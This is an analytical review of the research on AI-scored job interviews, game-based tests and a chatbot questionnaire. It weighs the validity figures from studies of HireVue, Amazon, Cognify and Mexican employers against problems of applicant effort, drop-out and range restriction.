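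In the main experiment, the group that exaggerated most also got the highest AI scores, averaging 61.4 out of 100 against 56.8 for each of the other two groups. The score was meant to measure traits such as politeness and trustworthiness, but the software calculated it from facial expressions alone. The study therefore does not directly test software that reads transcripts, the kind that HireVue and Avery and colleagues describe.

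Transcripts might not help much. In the $50 experiment, people who watched the recordings used a checklist of 14 signs of a truthful account, such as specific details and remembered conversation. The totals correlated at only −0.13 with how much the applicants admitted inventing. If people with a checklist find so little evidence of invention in what applicants say, software reading the same words probably won't find much more.

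Human evaluators did notice the difference between the groups. On a 7-point scale of how much applicants seemed to be making things up, they gave those facing unexplained AI an average of 3.55, compared with 2.92 for those facing a person. But the evaluators had first read a writing sample from each applicant, which let them spot claims that didn't fit, and recruiters rarely have such a sample. In a separate experiment, when Lakhiwal and colleagues showed evaluators the AI scores, the evaluators anchored on them and discounted their own judgement. An employer that relies on recruiters to catch exaggeration should have them watch the recording before they see the score.

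It is less clear that AI makes people exaggerate more in general. *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews* (2025) found that applicants invented less when AI helped to assess the interview. *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces* (Suen and Hung, 2024) tested three versions of an AI interview on real applicants and found that the design could raise or lower both honest and deceptive self-promotion. *Do job candidates fake to AI* (2025) found that the effect depended on how conscientious applicants were and on whether a senior manager had warned them against faking. An employer can cheaply change at least two of these things, by explaining how the scoring works and by warning applicants that it will check their claims.

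How much exaggeration lowers a score's validity depends on who exaggerates. If exaggeration is unrelated to job performance, it adds noise. Exaggeration with a standard deviation half that of the honest part of the score would lower a validity of 0.20 to about 0.18. If the keenest applicants exaggerate most, the score will partly reflect keenness and may predict who stays, without measuring skill any better. If the least conscientious applicants exaggerate most, the score will favour people the employer would rather avoid, and validity could fall by much more than 0.02.

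## What validity studies of automated interviews found

Nearly every validity study of automated interviews includes only people who finished the interview. Any link between their scores and a later outcome can't come from separating finishers from dropouts, though it may still come from differences in effort among the finishers. Many of the studies also compare scores with something easier to collect than job performance, and companies that sell or use the software ran several of them.

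### Agreement with raters and with a second interview

Liff and colleagues, nearly all of them HireVue staff, built and tested the company's scoring models for 15 competencies. They hired 30 people with little experience of rating interviews, trained them, and had at least two of them mark each recorded answer. They trained a model on nine-tenths of the answers, used it to score the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every answer had a score from a model that had not been trained on it. The models' scores correlated with the raters' marks at 0.66 on average, ranging from 0.55 for team orientation to 0.74 for compassion.

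The reliability of the raters' averaged marks was also 0.66, so a second panel of the same size should agree with the first at about that level. The software therefore matched the panel about as well as another panel would have.

The researchers also compared scores from people who had answered questions on the same competency twice, because they had applied again or applied elsewhere. Across 181,745 pairs of scores, usually a week or two apart, the correlation averaged 0.72. It was 0.82 for communication, which the software averages over all the questions, and only 0.51 for safety. Studies of human-marked interviews a year apart have found correlations of around 0.3, though a year is a much longer gap.

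So the scores measure something lasting about a person, but that could be skill, fluency or a habit of giving short answers. The competency scores also overlap. Most correlate with the others at 0.48 to 0.61 on average. Communication correlates with the rest at 0.74, which is higher than its 0.66 agreement with raters' judgments of the same applicants' communication. An employer that receives five competency scores therefore gets much less than five separate pieces of information, and part of every score probably reflects how well the applicant talks.

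Hickman and colleagues tested whether a model still works when the interview questions change, which matters because some vendors let employers write their own. Their main samples had 1,073 people in three groups, one of online workers and two of students, and each group answered different questions. The researchers trained models on one group and tested them on the others. Only the models trained on observers' ratings of personality kept some validity with new questions, and even those models agreed only modestly with the ratings. Liff and colleagues put this agreement at 0.37 on average. They put the correlation between scores from two interviews about two weeks apart, which 99 more students took, at 0.50.

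Nobody in these groups was applying for a job. Apart from personality ratings, the only outcomes were students' self-reported grades and admission-test scores. In its *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, SIOP, the US professional society for workplace psychologists, repeats the researchers' advice that employers should proceed cautiously.

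Sales is one job where the interview resembles the work. Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI and AI-Hybrids Detect Persuasion Skills?*, built models that use the words, voice and body language in recorded sales conversations. Wisconsin School of Business' *Fewer Headaches, Better Candidates* describes 195 role-plays in which a student pitched to a company representative playing the buyer, with more than 1,752 evaluations from industry judges, about nine per recording. One model used only the recording, and a hybrid combined software with human judgement. Unlike one-way interviews, these conversations were two-way. But the models predict judges' ratings of the same pitch, not later sales, so their scores could reflect what impresses judges without identifying who sells well.

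### Scores and performance at work

HireVue's evidence that its scores predict performance comes from five US employers. Liff and colleagues applied the finished models, without retraining, to interviews at these employers, which supplied the outcomes.

| Job | Outcome | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling health insurance by phone | Revenue relative to marketing spend | 228 | 0.27 |
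| Call centre of a sporting-goods chain | Mix of supervisors' evaluations, keeping to standards and customer surveys | 165 | 0.23 |
| Call centre of a healthcare company | Customer satisfaction survey | 259 | 0.26 |
| Maintenance at a manufacturer | Supervisor's rating after 90 days | 292 | 0.20 |
| Insurance call centre | Supervisor's rating after 90 days | 180 | 0.23 |

The average correlation between interview scores and job performance, weighted by group size, is 0.24, and the true value probably lies between about 0.18 and 0.29. At 0.24, about 58 of every 100 hires in the top half by score would perform better than the median hire, so the prediction is useful but weak. The correlation also varies little across the five employers, given how small the groups are.

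Four of the five groups were job applicants. The third group, at the healthcare company, was current staff who had little reason to try hard. Judging by the paper's demographic counts, more than 29,000 applicants took the interviews at the other four employers, and the researchers had outcomes for 865 of them, or about 3%. They had little information on how the employers combined the scores with other hiring steps, so they did not correct the correlations for range restriction. If the scores influenced hiring, the correlations are probably too low, and careless answers are unlikely to explain them at those four employers, because few applicants who answered carelessly would have been hired. If the employers ignored the scores, careless answers could explain more of the correlations.

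Anyone who resigned in the first weeks has no 90-day rating, so the ratings may leave out some of the least interested hires. The ratings also had only three levels, from not meeting expectations to exceeding them, which hides most differences between ordinary workers.

Four of the five jobs were in call centres, where the work is mostly talking clearly. The lowest correlation was for the 292 maintenance workers, the only group whose job is not mainly talking. They answered a single scored question, about safety, which is also the competency with the lowest retest correlation. The weaker result could come from the type of job or from the noise in a single answer. This is the only group relevant to an employer hiring for a warehouse.

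Nobody scored these interviews by hand, so the paper can't show whether the software predicts performance better or worse than a recruiter would. The uncorrected 0.32 for structured interviews with human raters comes from other people in other jobs. Liff and colleagues did not test whether the score improves on predictions made from the résumé. They also don't explain how they chose these five employers from HireVue's many clients, and a vendor has little reason to publish a validation that failed. Still, their range of 0.20 to 0.27 is more modest than the 0.25 to 0.49 that Leutner and colleagues advertise for HireVue's assessments.

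In *Validity evidence for personality scores from algorithms trained on low-stakes verbal data*, Stevenor, Hickman and colleagues (2024) trained personality models on low-stakes interviews and applied them to interviews with real job applicants. The models processed transcripts in much the same way as HireVue's. For 107 applicants, the models' scores were closer to interviewers' ratings of personality than to ratings by the applicants themselves or their references.

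The researchers had supervisors' ratings for only 25 people. The correlations between these ratings and the software's scores were weak to moderate, and none was statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.24, a sample of 25 would detect it only about one time in five, and a reliable test would need more than 130 people, so the result is not evidence for or against HireVue's figure. Stevenor and colleagues also found large correlations between word count and every personality score except emotional stability, although the software had information other than the length of the answers. People who said little tended to get low scores for several traits at once.

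### Amazon's test on its own staff

Amazon developed its own software for scoring speech. In *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, Liu, McNeney and colleagues, all of whom worked for Amazon, invited 9,940 interns and recent graduates in professional jobs at a large technology company. Participants recorded spoken answers to five connected workplace scenarios as if applying for a job like their own. About a third of those invited, 3,174 people, took part in return for an icon on their internal company profile. The instructions asked for one to two minutes per scenario, but the average answer lasted 43 seconds.

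Forty workplace psychologists marked the answers for seven skills, such as active listening and decision making. The researchers then trained a language model to reproduce the average marks, using only participants rated by at least five psychologists. On answers held back for testing, the model's scores correlated with those averages at 0.66 to 0.74, depending on the skill. These correlations are close to HireVue's figure, though Amazon had far more raters per person.

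Managers rated the participants' work, and the researchers dropped ratings in which the manager had little confidence. Among the 290 people whose answers were not used to train the model, the seven skill scores had correlations of 0.08 to 0.17 with overall performance and 0.11 to 0.21 with a second set of ratings on teamwork, communication and decisions. The average of the seven scores had a correlation of 0.12 with overall performance and 0.15 with the second set. At a correlation of 0.12, about 54 of every 100 people who scored in the top half would perform above the median, only slightly more than the 50 expected by chance.

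Amazon had already selected these people with tests and structured interviews, which narrows the differences between them. After correcting for this and for noise in the ratings, the researchers report 0.23 and 0.21. Those estimates are more relevant to an applicant pool, but almost half of the 0.23 comes from the corrections. Since none of the participants was applying for a job, it is also unclear whether real applicants would answer the same way.

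The psychologists did no better than the software. Their averaged marks correlated with the two sets of ratings at 0.13 and 0.14. These averages are harder to match than one psychologist's marks, because any two psychologists agreed at only 0.21 to 0.29. Averaging five people with that level of agreement raises the reliability from about 0.27 to 0.65, so a single psychologist would probably have reached only about 0.08 instead of 0.13. The software seems to have captured the shared judgement of a large panel, which few employers could afford to convene for every applicant.

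As the simplest check for effort, Liu and colleagues also correlated the number of words each person spoke with the two sets of performance ratings. The correlations were −0.01 and 0.02. Answer length can't account for the correlations between interview scores and performance at Amazon, because it would have to be related to both. With 290 people, though, a true correlation of up to about 0.13 between length and performance is still possible. The participants were also employees who had volunteered, and most gave short answers. Length might predict more among real applicants, since some want the job and others barely try.

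The researchers then tested whether the simulation improved the prediction of performance beyond the assessments Amazon already used. They could do this only for the job with the most people in the sample, which left 135 people. Existing assessments explained 2.4% of the variation in performance, and adding the simulation raised this by 2.8 percentage points, to 5.2% (p = 0.05). With a group this small, the true increase could be anything from almost nothing to about 10 points.

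The gain looks large next to the 2.4% partly because Amazon had used the existing assessments to hire these people, which narrowed the range of their scores on those assessments. It had not used the simulation to select anyone. Among applicants, the existing assessments would probably explain more, and the simulation's relative contribution would be smaller. Koenig et al. (2023), the joint paper that includes the Amazon study, describe the result as adding "slightly to validity".

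Liu and colleagues surveyed managers only about the employees who took part, so nobody knows whether those volunteers were better workers than the 6,766 employees who did not. Managers could also have rated the non-participants. Surveying them about a few hundred would have shown whether finishing a voluntary recording predicts performance among people doing the same jobs, although employees with nothing to gain may decline for different reasons than applicants do.

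### Much higher figures from written tests

Software that scores writing has produced larger correlations. In an assessment centre, trained assessors rate candidates for senior jobs as they work through simulated business problems. *Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection* (Bronkhorst and Becker, 2026) reports correlations of 0.51 to 0.54 between software's scores on such exercises and real-world outcomes, more than twice the correlations HireVue found.

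*Can an algorithm judge a future leader?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a model built from the written answers of 15,411 applicants for leadership jobs at 283 companies. Each applicant had written about 2,200 words on roughly 20 problems. Software grouped words and ideas that tended to occur together into 38 themes, and psychologists interpreted each theme as a competency, such as strategic thinking. Experts then labelled examples to train the model to recognise each competency. In a new group of 1,168 applicants, the model's scores correlated at 0.63 with the marks of three assessors who each had more than 30 years' experience.

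The evidence about outcomes is much thinner. One test covered 80 leaders at a manufacturing company that was auditing its existing managers. The correlation was 0.51, but with 80 people the true value could be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.66. Dolan's article describes the outcome as career progression, some of which may have happened before the managers were assessed. A manager who has already won several promotions has more experience to draw on when writing about strategy, so a successful career could produce the high score. Bronkhorst also works for Evalex Talent Solutions, an assessment firm.

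Five recorded interview answers of under two minutes each come to well under half of those 2,200 words, and they describe past events instead of solving a set problem. The written answers also date from 2012 to 2021, before applicants could use ChatGPT to draft them. So the figures of 0.51 to 0.54 are weak support for a claim about video interviews, even though a vendor could truthfully quote them as the validity of "AI scoring".

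### Software, recruiters and new jobs a year later

Avery and colleagues provide the best evidence that a score can predict something beyond whether an applicant finishes the interview. The Australian Research Council funded them, not a vendor, though they thank HireVue's Joshua Liff for feedback. The platform's software scored each completed interview, and at least one of four professional recruiters scored the same recording with the same guide. The recruiters earned a fixed wage, couldn't use AI tools on the recordings, and didn't know that software was also scoring the interviews. The LinkedIn outcomes cover both high and low scorers, so range restriction is much less of a problem than in a study of only the people hired.

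The table shows the percentage-point change in each outcome associated with a score one standard deviation higher. Every row includes only people who finished the interview.

| Score | New job or role | Unemployed person now in work | Senior job title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's interview score | +7.2 | +7.9 | +6.1 |
| Recruiter's interview score | +3.9 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Résumé score | +5.4 | +4.9 | −0.1 |
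| Software's score, with the other two included | +6.4 | +8.0 | +8.0 |

About 44% of finishers had a new job or role. The rate was roughly 51% for those one standard deviation above the average on the software's score and 37% for those one standard deviation below it, a change of about 7.2 points per standard deviation. (The paper's text gives 9.5 points in one place, but only the 7.2 in its table of results fits the 2.0% of variation that the score explained.) The correlation between score and outcome is about 0.14. This is direct evidence that a score can predict success in the job market among people who have all finished, but the study did not measure performance in a job.

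The software's interview score kept most of its predictive power when the researchers added the recruiter's score and the résumé score. The recruiter's and résumé scores together explained 1.6% of the variation in who had a new job, about half as much as the software's and résumé scores together. The recruiter's score contributed only 0.8 points once the software's score was included. An employer with both the software and a résumé score would have gained almost nothing on this measure by paying recruiters to score the recordings.

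Avery and colleagues conclude that the software predicts success "substantially better than human recruiters". The gap between 7.2 and 3.9 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. With both scores in the same regression, the software's advantage for new jobs was 5.8 points with a standard error of 3.3, so the true advantage could be anywhere from about zero to 12 points. The 10.8-point advantage for unemployed applicants is also near the limit of what chance could produce. The advantage is clear only for senior job titles, which partly reflect jobs people held before the interview.

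The number of markers seems to explain little of the difference. Most recordings had one human marker, while the software had learned from panels of two or three, so the comparison may also have been unfair to the recruiters. But the recruiters agreed with one another at 0.66, and at that level averaging three of them would raise the 3.9 points to about 4.4.

Other features of the recruiters' marking probably matter more. When Avery and colleagues added the five questions one at a time, the software's marks explained more of the variation in new jobs with each question, but the recruiters' marks explained hardly any more after the first. The recruiters' first mark for an applicant correlated above 0.80 with their later ones, compared with about 0.5 for the software. Their marks also predicted new jobs less well as the day went on. Nearly half of them fell between 3 and 4 out of 5, which made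 it hard to distinguish good applicants from very good ones. The recruiters whose marks varied more seemed to predict better, but with only four recruiters the evidence is weak.

An employer could fix some of this without software by having recruiters score every applicant's answer to one question before moving on to the next, as HireVue's own raters do. Avery and colleagues did not test whether this would close the gap.

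### Could effort explain the new jobs?

Avery and colleagues report that the software's score still predicted who found a new job after they controlled for education, experience, employment status and the job applied for. This relationship also held among people who had recently reacted to posts on LinkedIn and so were more likely to have up-to-date profiles. The controls they list do not include answer length, time spent or how many other applications someone had sent. Effort alone could produce a correlation as small as 0.14 if a fifth of finishers barely tried and were also less likely to find work. The result excludes the shortest interviews, which the software could not score.

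The recruiters' marks predicted a new job less well than the software's did, which is evidence against effort being the whole explanation. The recruiters heard the same curt answers, so if those were the main predictor, their marks should have predicted a new job almost as well. But their marks were also noisier, which could account for part of the gap.

The researchers also found LinkedIn profiles for applicants in every group, including those who did not finish the interview and those who only had to click a link. They don't report a direct comparison, but their regressions imply that 43.9% of finishers and 43.1% of all applicants had a new job or role. Because the researchers assigned applicants to the groups at random, all applicants are a fair substitute for those invited to record an interview. Choosing at random from the finishers would therefore have raised the new-job rate by less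 than 1 percentage point, or between about −2 and 4 points after allowing for chance. If keen job hunters had been more likely both to finish and to find work, the gap should have been clearly larger.

Choosing the top-scoring half of finishers would have raised the rate by about 6 points, and choosing the top quarter by about 9. In this experiment, scores probably had a larger effect on new jobs than completion did. The micro1 data suggest the opposite, since the rate was about 4 points higher for finishers and the AI's pass mark added little that could be distinguished from chance. The micro1 interview was longer, the researchers checked LinkedIn sooner, and they compared people who passed with people who failed, which uses less information than the full range of scores. Either pattern could appear at another employer.

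Avery and colleagues could test the effort explanation further by adding each transcript's word count to the regression and seeing how much of the 7.2 points remains.

### Scores from large language models

Large language models can score transcripts without first training on thousands of graded answers. Most research on this approach tests whether the scores agree with personality ratings, much as Hickman and colleagues did with older methods. Researchers who also have a chatbot ask the questions report that short answers with little detail limit how accurately the software can score personality. They found only some evidence that the scores improve predictions based on other measures.

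A score's agreement with a personality rating, like its agreement with raters' marks, does not establish how well it predicts job performance. If the score correlates at 0.5 with a rating that correlates at 0.2 with performance, the score's correlation with performance may be only 0.10, and an employer would need about 800 hires to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small.

The vendor can also replace the underlying model or reword its instructions at any time, and a validity study of last year's version may not apply to this year's. HireVue's regression has fixed weights until someone retrains it, so a study of it stays relevant for longer. A buyer should ask which model and instructions produced the scores in any study the vendor cites, and whether the vendor has rescored the same recordings since changing either. If the old and new scores correlate at 0.95, the old evidence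 probably still applies, but at 0.6 the vendor effectively has a new test.

### Which studies dealt with effort and non-finishers

The table covers the studies that compared scores for spoken answers with a measure from outside the recording. It omits Chakraborty and colleagues' role-plays, because the judges rated the same conversation that the software scored, and Bronkhorst and Becker's exercises, because candidates wrote their answers.

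| Study | People and outcome | Dealt with effort? | Followed non-finishers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liff and colleagues | 1,124 employees at five organisations; sales, customer surveys, supervisor ratings | No | No |
| Hickman and colleagues | Students in mock interviews; self-reported grades and test scores | No, and word count is one of the model's inputs | No, as nobody was applying for a job |
| Stevenor and colleagues | 25 people; supervisor ratings | Partly: found that most scores rise with word count | No |
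| Liu and colleagues | 290 Amazon employees; manager ratings | Partly: found that word count did not predict ratings | No, managers rated participants only |
| Avery and colleagues | About 800 applicants; new job or role on LinkedIn | No, apart from 25 very short interviews that got no score | Yes, on LinkedIn, but without a direct comparison with finishers |

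## What studies of game-based and chat-based tests found

Most research on game-based assessments does not measure job performance. Many studies measure how applicants react to a game, and others compare scores on the game with scores on an older test of the same ability. Researchers can collect either kind of data from a group of students in an afternoon.

### How play becomes a score

Games that measure thinking skills are often based on ordinary test questions, such as mentally rotating a pattern of shapes to find its match. Leutner and Aichholzer (2020) explain in *Digital Video and Game Based Assessments*, a chapter about HireVue's tools, that a game can make players do the same task quickly, adding shapes, colours and distractions as they succeed. Some games record reaction times, mouse movements and the order of the player's actions, as well as how far the player gets.

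In theory-driven scoring, the designers decide in advance what the game measures and which actions reveal it. HireVue takes this approach with its cognitive games but also uses a model to score them. The company had 711 people play the games and take an established ability test, then trained the model to combine the play data into a score that matches the test result.

In data-driven scoring, software searches the gameplay data for any pattern that correlates with an outcome the employer cares about, such as sales, rather than starting from an ability to measure. The designers may not know why the two are related.

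### What a model can learn from current staff

To build a data-driven model, an employer needs players whose job outcomes it already knows, and its own staff are the quickest source. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes the method for résumés. A vendor feeds current employees' résumés and sales figures into software, which finds the keywords that successful employees share. Game data can replace the résumés. But current staff have little to gain from a game, so how they play depends partly on how willing they are to go along with a request from HR.

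Suppose 200 salespeople take a game-based test, and 100 of them sell well. Of the good sellers, 80 take the game seriously, compared with 50 of the others. Serious players pause less and give up less, so a model trained on this data gives higher scores to people who play that way. Among the 130 serious players, 62% sell well, compared with 29% of the other 70, which gives a correlation of 0.31 between serious play and sales. If the employer then uses the model on applicants, and 95% of both the good and the poor sellers play seriously, that correlation is zero.

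Testing the model on staff left out of its training data would not expose this problem, because serious play is linked to sales among them too. The employer would have to test it on applicants, or at least on new hires, and wait to see how they performed.

*MentalGame* (2026) describes a mobile game built to predict who is suited to software development. The study found that "proper" candidates won more puzzles and paused, retried and surrendered less. Winning puzzles may well reflect skill, but pausing and surrendering could reflect either poor persistence at work or boredom with the game.

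Comparing applicants with staff has similar problems. In a pilot described in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Impact Hiring*, 600 young people in community programmes played games made by the company Knack, and 83% matched or exceeded the scores of average performers in at least one job at four companies. Comparing each person with several jobs makes a high figure easier to reach. If only 35% of a group met the standard for any given job, 82% would meet it for at least one of four unrelated jobs. The young people may also have tried harder than the jobholders whose scores set the standard.

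Pymetrics, a company that scores custom-built games with its own algorithms, let outside researchers examine its software. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) covers whether the models treat demographic groups fairly. A model can pass that test and still select people who like games, whether or not they would perform well on the job.

### Agreement with established tests

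*The Relationship Between Game-Related Assessment and Traditional Measures of Cognitive Ability* (2024) pooled 52 samples with more than 6,100 adults. Game scores correlated at 0.30 with traditional ability tests, or 0.45 after correction. Scores from games designed to measure cognitive ability correlated no more strongly with the tests than scores from games designed for other purposes, including entertainment. So a vendor's claim that it designed a game to measure reasoning is weak evidence that the game does so.

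Individual games can measure cognitive ability much better than the average. Landers, Armstrong and colleagues (2022), in *Theory-Driven Game-Based Assessment of General Cognitive Ability*, tested a set of short games, sold as Cognify, on 633 students. Performance across the games correlated at 0.97 with general cognitive ability, after a statistical model removed noise by comparing only what the games had in common with what the tests had in common. Actual game scores would correlate less strongly with actual test scores. HireVue reports correlations of 0.51 to 0.67 for actual scores, depending on the combination of games. In *Can we playfully measure cognitive ability?* (2024), a game built in Minecraft correlated at 0.51 with a paper test of the same abilities.

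Personality has proved harder to measure. HumRRO, a US research organisation, describes a three-year effort by researchers and game developers to build games that measure facets of conscientiousness. *Individual differences at play* (Wu, Mulfinger and colleagues, 2022), which appears to report the same project, found that two such games, Click Town and Word Find, measured verbal ability and reasoning better than personality. A model of the detailed play data from Cognify likewise predicted students' cognitive ability but not their conscientiousness. An employer that buys a conscientiousness game may therefore get a rough intelligence test, which could still help it hire but would duplicate any ability test it already uses.

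Boutrouille, Fichet and Dinet (2026) tested three parts of Yuzu, a game set on a space station, in *A Serious Game for Soft Skills Assessment in Human Resources*. Two of the three authors work for the company that makes Yuzu. The 39 participants also took an established test for each part.

The game's listening score correlated at 0.89 with a standard questionnaire, but that part of the game is itself a questionnaire with a story around it. Average decision-making scores in the game and in the original task were statistically equivalent, but this does not show that the same people did well on both. The teamwork part, which scores the player's choices in dialogue, had correlations between −0.07 and 0.13 with the reference questionnaire, because nearly everyone chose the cooperative lines. Job applicants would have even more reason to choose them.

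Ability tests correlate at about 0.24 with job performance before corrections, so a game's agreement with an ability test implies only modest prediction of performance. If a game carries no other information about performance, HireVue's correlations of 0.51 to 0.67 with ability tests would imply that the game correlates at 0.12 to 0.16 with performance, and the pooled correlation of 0.30 would imply 0.07.

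### Prediction of job performance

*Game-related assessments for personnel selection* (Ramos-Villagrasa and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 34 articles, 29 of them empirical. More than half of the empirical studies examined how applicants react to games. Most used students, so the usual outcome was grades. In one study, workers rated their own performance. In another, more than a thousand applicants played a business simulation, and their scores correlated with their results in an assessment centre. Only Landers and colleagues used ratings from supervisors.

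Those ratings covered 49 employees, and their correlation with game scores was 0.29. With so few employees, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.53. The estimate is close to the 0.24 for ordinary ability tests, as we would expect if the games measure the same thing. Among the students, game scores correlated at 0.16 with grades. Adding the traditional tests to the game score improved the prediction of grades, but adding the game score to the tests did not. An employer that already tests ability therefore has little reason to add the game, unless it wants applicants to enjoy the process more. The review reached a similar conclusion about games in general.

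Ramos-Villagrasa and Fernández-del-Río (2023), in *Predictive Validity, Applicant Reactions, and Influence of Personal Characteristics*, tested whether Nawaiam, a commercial game that describes a player's personality, predicted four kinds of job performance. The game predicted one, adapting to change. Adding its scores to those from a personality questionnaire explained a further 10.7 percentage points of the variation in that outcome. But the 182 participants, mostly undergraduates, rated their own performance, and only 77 of them had a job. Testing four outcomes also made it more likely that one would show a positive result by chance.

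Vendors report larger effects. In Criteria Corp's *Cognify Predicts Success Across a Wide Range of Performance Metrics*, managers rated 115 South African employees on a scale from 1 to 7. Employees with average or better Cognify scores had a mean rating of 6.15, compared with 4.52 for the rest. If ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a wide spread for such a scale, a gap that large would normally require a correlation of nearly 0.7 between Cognify scores and ratings. Two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlate at only about 0.61.

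The mix of people is the more likely explanation. They ranged from semi-skilled workers to top managers in several industries, and senior staff may both score higher and get better ratings. Comparing employees within the same job would remove that effect. HireVue's chapter has no comparable figures for games because its table of job outcomes covers only video assessments.

### A chat-based test at three Mexican employers

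*Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026), the largest recent field study with workplace outcomes, uses data from a Mexican hiring platform that gives applicants a questionnaire through a WhatsApp chatbot. Applicants rate how strongly they agree with 42 statements covering seven traits, including diligence, emotional control and rule adherence. One statement resembles "I cannot leave a task unfinished."

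When a new client joins, the platform first collects data while the firm hires as usual. New hires answer the 42 statements, and the firm records whether they are still there after 90 days. This gave the researchers data on 8,119 hires at three large employers, in jobs such as warehouse work, deliveries and retail. They did not have access to the platform's own models, so they built their own from the same answers, without using age, sex or education.

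For each firm they trained a random forest, a model that averages the votes of hundreds or thousands of decision trees, each of which sorts people by their answers to particular questions. The table shows how well the models ranked workers. A figure of 0.855 means that, given one worker who stayed more than 90 days and one who left sooner, the model gives the higher rank to the one who stayed longer 85.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

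| Employer | Hires | Stayed beyond 90 days | Ranking by the firm's own model | Ranking by the other two firms' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, consumer goods | 1,682 | 35.8% | 0.855 | 0.485 and 0.494 |
| B, coffee chain | 3,123 | 66.1% | 0.891 | 0.507 and 0.514 |
| C, clothing and textiles shops | 3,314 | 41.2% | 0.914 | 0.473 and 0.483 |

The figures for a firm's own model are very high, equivalent to correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 with staying if scores follow a bell curve among both stayers and leavers. At firm A, about 60% of the better-scoring half would have stayed, compared with 11% of the other half. On the same ranking measure as the firm-model figures, HireVue reports 0.68 for a video assessment that predicted whether 696 shop workers stayed a year.

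Nobody used the answers to hire these workers, so the scores did not narrow the range of people hired, and a manager could not have favoured high scorers. The firms still chose the workers by their usual methods, so the result describes people they would have hired anyway. The result is also about whether workers stayed, not how well they did the job, and staying depends heavily on wanting the job.

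#### How the researchers tested the models

The researchers randomly divided each firm's hires into three parts, with the same share of stayers in each. They used two parts to choose the model's settings and train it, then scored the hires in the third. They repeated this until every hire had a score from a model that had not used that person's record. They had chosen the random forest over four other types of model using all the data, which could have made the results look slightly better, but three of the other four also scored above 0.8.

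This guards well against a model that merely memorises its training data, but less well if the same information appears on both sides of the split. The researchers split the data by application, not by person, so if a worker appears twice with the same answers and outcome, the model could match the worker's answers to the known outcome instead of predicting anything. Colleagues hired in the same week for the same branch could cause a milder version of the problem. The fifth type of model, a simple regression that adds up the answers, reached only 0.53 to 0.58, so nearly all the predictive power lies in complicated combinations of answers, where such matching is easiest. This is only a possibility, and the researchers could check it by keeping all of a person's records, and all of a branch's hires, on the same side of the split. Training on earlier hires and testing on later ones would be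 closer still to how an employer uses a score.

A model's ranking of applicants also depends a good deal on whose answers it was trained on. When the researchers trained two models, each on a random half of the same firm's hires, the models' rankings of later applicants correlated at only 0.38 to 0.45. Each model still ranked people who stayed above people who left about 79 to 85% of the time.

#### Could careless answers explain it?

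Alidaee and colleagues report no check for careless answers. A new hire who taps the same reply 42 times may also quit in the second week, and the model would learn that pattern as readily as any sign of diligence. The failure of the simple regression does not rule this out, because adding up answers is a poor way to detect careless ones.

The last column of the table is better evidence against careless answering as the explanation. Applicants who don't read the questions should be poor prospects at both a coffee chain and a warehouse, so a model that detected carelessness at one firm should have worked at least a little at the others, and none did. Careless answering could look different or mean different things from firm to firm, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

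The researchers' explanation for the models' failure to transfer between firms is that different firms suit different people. For workers in the middle of the range, the link between a higher emotional control score and leaving was 8 to 10 percentage points stronger at firm B than at firm C. However, only 13 of 105 such comparisons between firms showed a clear difference, and in nine of those 13 the data were sparse. The models could also have failed to transfer because each had learned something peculiar to its firm's records.

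The result means that strong figures from another company may be of no use to a buyer. HireVue's general interview models, by contrast, had some predictive power at five employers without any retraining, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.27. These correlations were much lower than those of the Mexican models at their own firms.

The study also does not show what happens once the answers affect hiring. The researchers scored 172,242 applications submitted after the firms adopted the platform, but did not know how long any of those applicants stayed. An applicant who suspects that the answers matter can easily guess the right reply to a statement about working harder than the company requires.

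### Drop-out and effort in games and interviews

HireVue reports that 95% of applicants who start its games finish them. That figure, like Talogy's for ordinary tests, leaves out people who never started, so it isn't comparable with the 40% who finished the one-way interview in the experiment by Avery and colleagues. Comparing drop-out would require randomly assigning applicants to a game, an interview or neither, and none of the game studies here did that.

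The Nawaiam study reported dropouts and unscored players more fully than most studies do. Of 244 people who filled in the questionnaire, 225 installed and played the game. But 38 of those 225, or 17%, played too inconsistently for the software to assign them a profile, and then either refused a second attempt or got the same result again. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, the software could not score 25 of the roughly 1,000 people who finished. The Nawaiam players were volunteers with no job at stake, so real applicants might play more carefully. Employers still have reason to ask vendors how many finished games produce no usable score, since those applicants may be lost from the process much as non-finishers are.

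The Mexican study included only workers who had answered all 42 statements. The firms presumably also knew how long the other workers stayed, and comparing the two groups would have shown whether finishing the questionnaire predicts staying.

Supporters of games argue that people who enjoy a test try harder at it. The evidence on enjoyment is mixed. Applicants rated the Minecraft game worse than the paper test, while Nawaiam's players found the game slightly more comfortable than a questionnaire. *Cognitive Ability Testing in the Workplace* (2025) describes a study where apprenticeship applicants liked a game-like test more than research volunteers did. These ratings don't measure whether people finished the test or how hard they tried.

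Effort probably still affects game scores. The same article notes that games may also measure engagement, persistence and familiarity with gaming. A player who isn't trying fails early and reaches only a low level, as a player of low ability would. With interviews, an employer can at least count the words in each answer, and Amazon's researchers found that the count did not predict performance. Reaction times and abandoned levels could similarly indicate effort in games, but none of the studies that compared game scores with managers' ratings reports checking them.

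## What experiments with AI interviews in live hiring found

Validity studies can show that high scorers do better than low scorers, but not what an employer would have got without the tool. An experiment can show this because it assigns the tool at random, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. What an experiment randomizes determines which claim it can test. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned interview formats and learned who drops out. Aka and colleagues ran two experiments at micro1, and Jabarian and Henkel ran one at a firm that recruits for call centres. These three followed applicants through to an employer's decision.

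| Experiment | What the random draw decided | What a difference between the groups measures |
|---|---|---|
| micro1, four technology jobs | Whether recruiters saw the AI's report on people who had all finished the interview | What the report adds to the résumé |
| micro1, one junior programming job | Whether applicants had to take the AI interview at all | Drop-out and the report together |
| Call-centre jobs in the Philippines | Whether a person or an AI asked the questions | The effect of changing the interviewer, with no automated score |

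### Recruiters with and without the AI's report

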